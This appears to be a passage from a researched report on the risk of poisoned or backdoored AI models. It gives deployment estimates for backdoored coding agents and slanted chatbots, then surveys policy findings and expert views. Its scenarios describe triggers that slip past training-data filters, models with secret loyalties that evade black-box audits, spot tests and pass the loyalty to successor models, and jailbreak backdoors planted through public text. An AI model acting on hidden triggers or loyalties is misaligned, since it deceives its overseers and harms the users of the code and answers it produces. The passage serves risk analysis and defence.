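where *D* is the number of downloads, *p* the share that go into production, *t* the share of those that meet the trigger, *s* the attack success rate and *m* the share of payloads that review misses.

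| Input | Value | Basis | Deployments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads (*D*) | 10,000 | Assumed | 10,000 |
| In production (*p*) | 5% | Assumed | 500 |
| Meet the trigger (*t*) | 2% | Assumed | 10 |
| Payload appears (*s*) | 96% | Highest rate for the coding agents described earlier | 9.6 |
| Missed by review (*m*) | 30% | Assumed | 2.9 |

The result is about three cases. This overstates the number because it counts every download as a separate possible deployment, and many downloads are repeats. The estimate also does not measure the damage, which could range from three broken hobby projects to breaches at three banks.

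Because the formula only multiplies, halving any input halves the result, so the least certain inputs matter most. The next table changes one input at a time. The low figure for downloads is the median for models on Hugging Face. The high figure is the download count of the fake OpenAI model in May 2026, which its creators may have inflated. The low success rate is the lowest that Zhan and colleagues measured for an ordinary backdoor after a developer's own training, with the trigger at a random point in the task. The other ranges are assumptions.

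| Input | Low value | Cases | High value | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 200 | 0.06 | 244,000 | 70 |
| In production | 0.1% | 0.06 | 20% | 12 |
| Meet the trigger | 0.01% | 0.01 | 100% | 144 |
| Payload appears | 7% | 0.2 | 100% | 3 |
| Missed by review | 1% | 0.1 | 100% | 10 |

The trigger has the widest range of any factor in the estimate. A secret phrase that the attacker never manages to deliver would cause almost no cases, while a common error message could reach every deployment. The success rate, which researchers have measured most often, has the narrowest range. Better data on who runs downloaded models and what input those models receive would improve the estimate far more than another laboratory test with a success rate near 100%.

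The larger numbers are less realistic than they look, because review also exposes the attack. In the original estimate, reviewers catch about seven payloads and miss three. If the trigger reached all 500 deployments, they would catch about 336. Once a reviewer recognised sabotage and reported it, the hub could remove the model and warn other users. A payload that looks like an ordinary bug would delay this.

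A poisoned base model can spread a backdoor to many descendants, though developers' further training can make it less reliable. Suppose the descendants have a million downloads in total and the other assumptions stay the same. If that training cuts the success rate to 7%, the estimate is 21 cases, seven times the original figure. At 76%, the rate the most persistent coding backdoor achieved, the estimate is 228. The hardest step would be getting a backdoor into such a popular base model.

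The number of downloads hardly matters in an attack on one organisation. If an attacker has already replaced a model that the target runs, and can send it the trigger, the first three inputs no longer apply. The chance that a single attempt gets past review is then 0.96 × 0.30, or about 29%. If the target's review of the model's actions missed only 1% of payloads, that chance would fall to about 1%.

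### An estimate for slanted answers

For propaganda, suppose a poisoned chatbot has 100 million users, 1% of them ask about the chosen subject, and its slanted answers change the choice of 2% of those who ask. One million people would ask, and 20,000 would change their choice. All three values are assumptions, although the last is similar to the change in voting intentions after a conversation with a persuasive chatbot in the US trial.

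The 20,000 figure applies only if the share of people who choose one option over another shifts by two percentage points. A two-point shift on the 100-point agreement scale used in many persuasion trials might change very few choices.

| Change to the assumptions | People who change their choice |
|---|---|
| None | 20,000 |
| 10 million users instead of 100 million | 2,000 |
| 0.1% ask about the subject | 2,000 |
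| 10% ask about the subject | 200,000 |
| The slant changes the choice of one in 200 | 5,000 |
| Half of the relevant answers are slanted | 10,000 |
| A third of the effect lasts a month | about 6,700 |
| Half are slanted and a third of the effect lasts | about 3,300 |

The number of users and their interest in the subject affect the estimate most. But people are probably harder to persuade on the subjects they ask about most. Many people ask about a presidential candidate, but most of them already have firm opinions. A slanted answer might have more influence on the few people who ask about an obscure local official. Using the highest value for every input would therefore overstate the effect.

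For an election, the estimate should include only people who can vote in it. If one in ten of the chatbot's users lived in the country holding the election, and they asked about the subject as often as other users did, the original estimate of 20,000 would fall to 2,000. That could decide a very close race but would be too few to change the result of most national ones. The figure could be higher, since someone might ask about a candidate many times before voting.

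The attacker also has to reach 100 million people. The largest chatbots mostly run on models that their providers trained themselves, so the attacker would need an insider or a successful attack on the training data. An outsider who publishes a poisoned open-weight model is more likely to reach business software, where few people ask about politics. A customer-service assistant would be better suited to slanted product recommendations.

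Slanted answers on this scale would be hard to keep secret. If one in 10,000 of the million people who asked about the subject complained, the provider would receive 100 complaints. But it might treat them as evidence of ordinary political bias, especially if every statement in the answers was true.

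## What governments and analysts conclude, and where they disagree

There is no confirmed case of harm from a poisoned model, so much of the debate depends on expert judgement about what attackers want and can do. Some of these experts have seen classified material. But many cite the same few experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each relied on different evidence.

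### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on their investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. In the fifth finding, the closest to poisoning, the committees conclude that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

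Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the tests cited as evidence. Independent researchers had found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. NIST and an American AI developer had also assessed the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself. An estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

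None of this is evidence of a planted backdoor. The coding tests can't distinguish sabotage from a side effect of political training, and the Zhipu assessment is about people misusing a model that works as its developer intended. The recent breaches at South Korean banks, which the committees' chairmen call an early warning, were also this kind of misuse. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

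The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, lists the focus as the models' origin, data and training, how companies acquire them, and possible unauthorised copying of American models. The committees were not mainly looking for backdoors. They had documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the three companies, which could show how the companies use Chinese models but probably not what is hidden in the weights. The committees also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex. These may contain stronger evidence, but the public cannot assess it.

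The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect the models to be harder to remove because copies are harder to trace.

This is mainly an argument about dependence, and it would apply even if no Chinese model were poisoned. The comparison with network equipment is weaker as an argument about sabotage. The maker of network equipment can often change it later through software updates, but a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers receives no changes unless it downloads a new version, so a backdoor would have to be in the weights when the company downloads them.

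Smalley and Bot Mutiny outline the report's 12 recommendations, which include an American programme for open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

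Better records would help companies find every product that contains a model after someone discovers a backdoor in it, but they would not reveal the backdoor in the first place. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, notes that bills of materials, digital signatures and records of a model's ancestry improve transparency without establishing that the model behaves safely.

Anysphere has told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*), but it has set no timetable.

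### Official technical assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a research review by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It covers tampering that gives a model a backdoor or a hidden objective, and reports that researchers disagree about whether security measures will be enough. This assessment does not include an estimate of how often attackers will attempt such tampering.

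Its chapter on human autonomy includes evidence on how severe the consequences could be. In a trial with 2,784 people who labelled data with an AI's help, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The trial didn't use a poisoned model, but the same habits would make reviewers less likely to stop harmful output from one.

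NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It describes what attackers can do, but the attacks it lists aren't necessarily common.

Reese and colleagues go further in the final report of TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on detecting backdoors. They call the threat "real and strategic" and the supply chain a major vulnerability, because no single organisation can fully vet the public data and third-party models it uses. Their judgement draws on years of experiments with deliberately poisoned models. These are strong evidence that the attack is possible, but they can't show whether any government has tried it.

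### A foreign service inside an AI company

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make the most detailed case for concern about states. Dave Banerjee is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. Their scenario is set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies.

In one hypothetical scenario, Chinese intelligence officers steal the login details of engineers at a leading AI company and learn how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the filters. The company's next coding model adds subtle security flaws to code that looks American, but rarely enough that they pass for ordinary AI mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the model, and the officers break in through the flaws. When the company discovers the backdoor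 nine months later, nobody can tell which code is safe.

In this scenario, the attackers avoid two of their usual problems. They don't have to persuade anyone to adopt their model, because millions of engineers already use it, and they know from the stolen information what will get through the filters.

In a blog post, Banerjee doubts parts of the scenario. A backdoor that responds to all American code would activate so often that the company might well notice it before release. Suppose 15% of the model's programs normally contain a security flaw, and the backdoor raises this to 17% for American code. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need to test about 5,300 American programs and 5,300 others. CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 was larger, so a test of this size is practical. But the company would have to think to compare the two groups, and its scanners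 would have to recognise subtle flaws.

A rare trigger phrase would be harder to find, but only code containing it would be at risk. Banerjee is more worried about this version, in which the attackers put the phrase into codebases they have already broken into. Attackers with that access could also add flaws directly, but with the backdoor, new flaws would keep appearing in the work of ordinary developers. Banerjee and Aarne describe a middle option that requires two triggers at once, such as signs of American code and the name of an organisation that the AI company would be unlikely to use in its tests.

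They also judge how likely different attackers are to try to tamper with a model.

| Attacker | Judgement | Main advantage | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Most likely | Money, skilled teams and secret software flaws | Diplomatic costs and retaliation if caught |
| Employee or executive | Moderately likely | Legitimate access | Criminal prosecution |
| Terrorist group | Moderately likely to try, but less likely than a state to succeed | Can poison public data without inside access | Small budget and limited skill |
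| Criminals seeking money | Not a leading candidate | Could profit from slanted trading advice | Ransomware and data theft pay better |
| AI system with its own aims | Probably not yet capable | Could help train its successor | The access its developer allows |

These ratings have no probabilities, so it is hard to know how much risk "moderately likely" means. As evidence about states, Banerjee and Aarne cite past sabotage such as Triton, malware that attacked industrial safety systems. This shows that attackers with a state's resources are willing to sabotage important technology, but not that they would choose to do it by poisoning a model.

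Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks of this general kind have already happened. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1, which let users get past the model's safeguards. In the blog post, Banerjee describes a similar case in which xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from X that were full of Pliny's prompts for evading safeguards, and a short command could then switch the safeguards off. Banerjee considers the Grok 4 case an accident.

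If these accounts are right, public text has created working backdoors in widely used models, although neither mentions anyone being harmed. The post describes no test of Grok with search switched off, so the chatbot may have looked up Pliny's posts instead of learning from them. Banerjee and Aarne cite the 250-document laboratory study in arguing that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning, but the study found no such trend.

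### Models loyal to one person or group

A model with a "secret loyalty" would look for ways to help a particular person, company or government in any situation, without the trigger that a backdoored model needs. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe threat in the long term, though they think current models aren't capable enough to scheme for an attacker.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, developed the political side of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). The paper argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace those helpers. A leader with secretly loyal AI systems could then do without the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. The argument is based on the history of coups and on forecasts of what AI will be able to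 do.

It also makes insiders at AI companies a central concern. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a chief executive can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence any internal review. Junior engineers have less authority but work directly with the training data and weights.

According to Banerjee, the danger depends on two assumptions: that training can reliably instil a loyalty in a model, and that other people would find it very hard to prove the model has it. Banerjee finds both plausible but is fairly uncertain. If both hold, a loyal model that helped to train its successor could pass the loyalty on. The assumptions are in some tension, because an attacker also needs to check that the training worked and that the loyalty will last. Knowing what to look for would give the attacker an advantage over an auditor, but perhaps not enough of one to rely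 on the model in a coup.

The first experiments are much more modest. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular person or organisation in a limited range of situations. These models fall between an ordinary backdoor, which has a fixed trigger, and the general loyalty that Forethought describes. They got past audits that examine only a model's answers. The researchers trained versions on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned. Even the lowest share is one example in 32. It is realistic for an insider or data supplier to poison that much, but not for someone posting on the web.

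The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers indirect evidence on whether more capable loyal models are likely. It describes experiments in which models could tell a test from real use, which would help a loyal model behave well during an audit. But it finds too little evidence to determine how such abilities will develop, and says that current systems pose no immediate risk of escaping human control.

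### Cheaper ways to attack

Several people, including some who worry about poisoning, have given different reasons to doubt the threat. Banerjee and Aarne rule out financially motivated criminals as the most likely attackers because tampering with a model takes a lot of skill for little money. They also describe poisoning public data as "spray and pray", because an outsider can't control whether the text survives filtering, enters the training set or has the intended effect.

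Attackers may not need to change the model. The security engineer Eric Rescorla notes in a working draft, *ai security policy* (ekr, 2026), that anyone who can give a model input can deliberately make it misbehave, and that nobody knows how to eliminate this risk. Prompt injections have become less successful over time, but in tests, skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Stolen passwords are another easy route, and the Miasma worm used them to spread without poisoning any model.

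Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, sees much of the danger in the software around a model. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, reports her view that an agent that can access files or run code can do far more than a chatbot that answers dangerous questions. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face similarly says that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including the agent's permissions and whether it runs in isolation. Hugging Face has an interest in this view because it hosts open-weight models, but the experiments on coding agents support it. Limits on permissions can stop a harmful command whether it comes from a backdoor or a prompt injection.

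An attacker who publishes a poisoned model can't choose who will adopt it and leaves a copy for investigators to examine. A state also risks retaliation if it is caught tampering with an American company's model. It might prefer to use a stolen password, which leaves less evidence of a long and expensive operation.

Those who are more concerned have replies to most of this. Profit matters less to an intelligence service, and an attacker who tampers with an already popular model doesn't have to persuade people to adopt it. A prompt injection has to reach the target each time, whereas a backdoor with a common trigger can keep working after the attacker has lost all access. Poisoning may also become more attractive as companies get better at blocking easier attacks.

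Banerjee warns against drawing comfort from the lack of known cases, because nobody hears about the most successful sabotage. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the US and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. This is a fair reason to expect some hidden cases, but it doesn't prove that any exist.

The two sides therefore disagree more about which attacker to plan for than about what is technically possible. The argument that attackers will choose cheaper methods is strong for criminals and for outsiders who can only post text or upload models. It is weaker for a state or an executive with access to a leading model's training, because such an attacker can reach many targets at once and may care more about secrecy than cost.

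### Whether country of origin is a good guide

American officials increasingly treat a model's origin as a measure of risk. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The case for such bans can rest on risks other than sabotage. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage and spreads security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

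Others suspect that DeepSeek's insecure code is intentional. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another US think tank, responded to CrowdStrike's test with the policy brief *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). CrowdStrike itself thought it unlikely that DeepSeek was deliberately trained to write insecure code. The dispute matters less to buyers than to a government deciding whether to accuse another government of sabotage.

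A model's origin is also hard to establish. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the technology company Cisco, which found that country labels can hide the earlier models a model depends on and the behaviour it inherits from them. A ban based on the final developer's name would have missed the Chinese model underlying Anysphere's Composer 2.

Chinese officials make the same kind of argument about American products. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they have called Anthropic's Claude Code a security back door. Each government has reason to worry about software from companies that a rival government could pressure, but each also has commercial and political reasons to warn people against the other's products.

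Avoiding foreign models can also weaken security. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

A model's country of origin is useful evidence about which government could pressure its developer. It is much less useful for guarding against hackers, dishonest employees or people who upload altered copies, because they can tamper with models from any country. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the poisoned model comes from an American company, so a ban on Chinese models would not block it.
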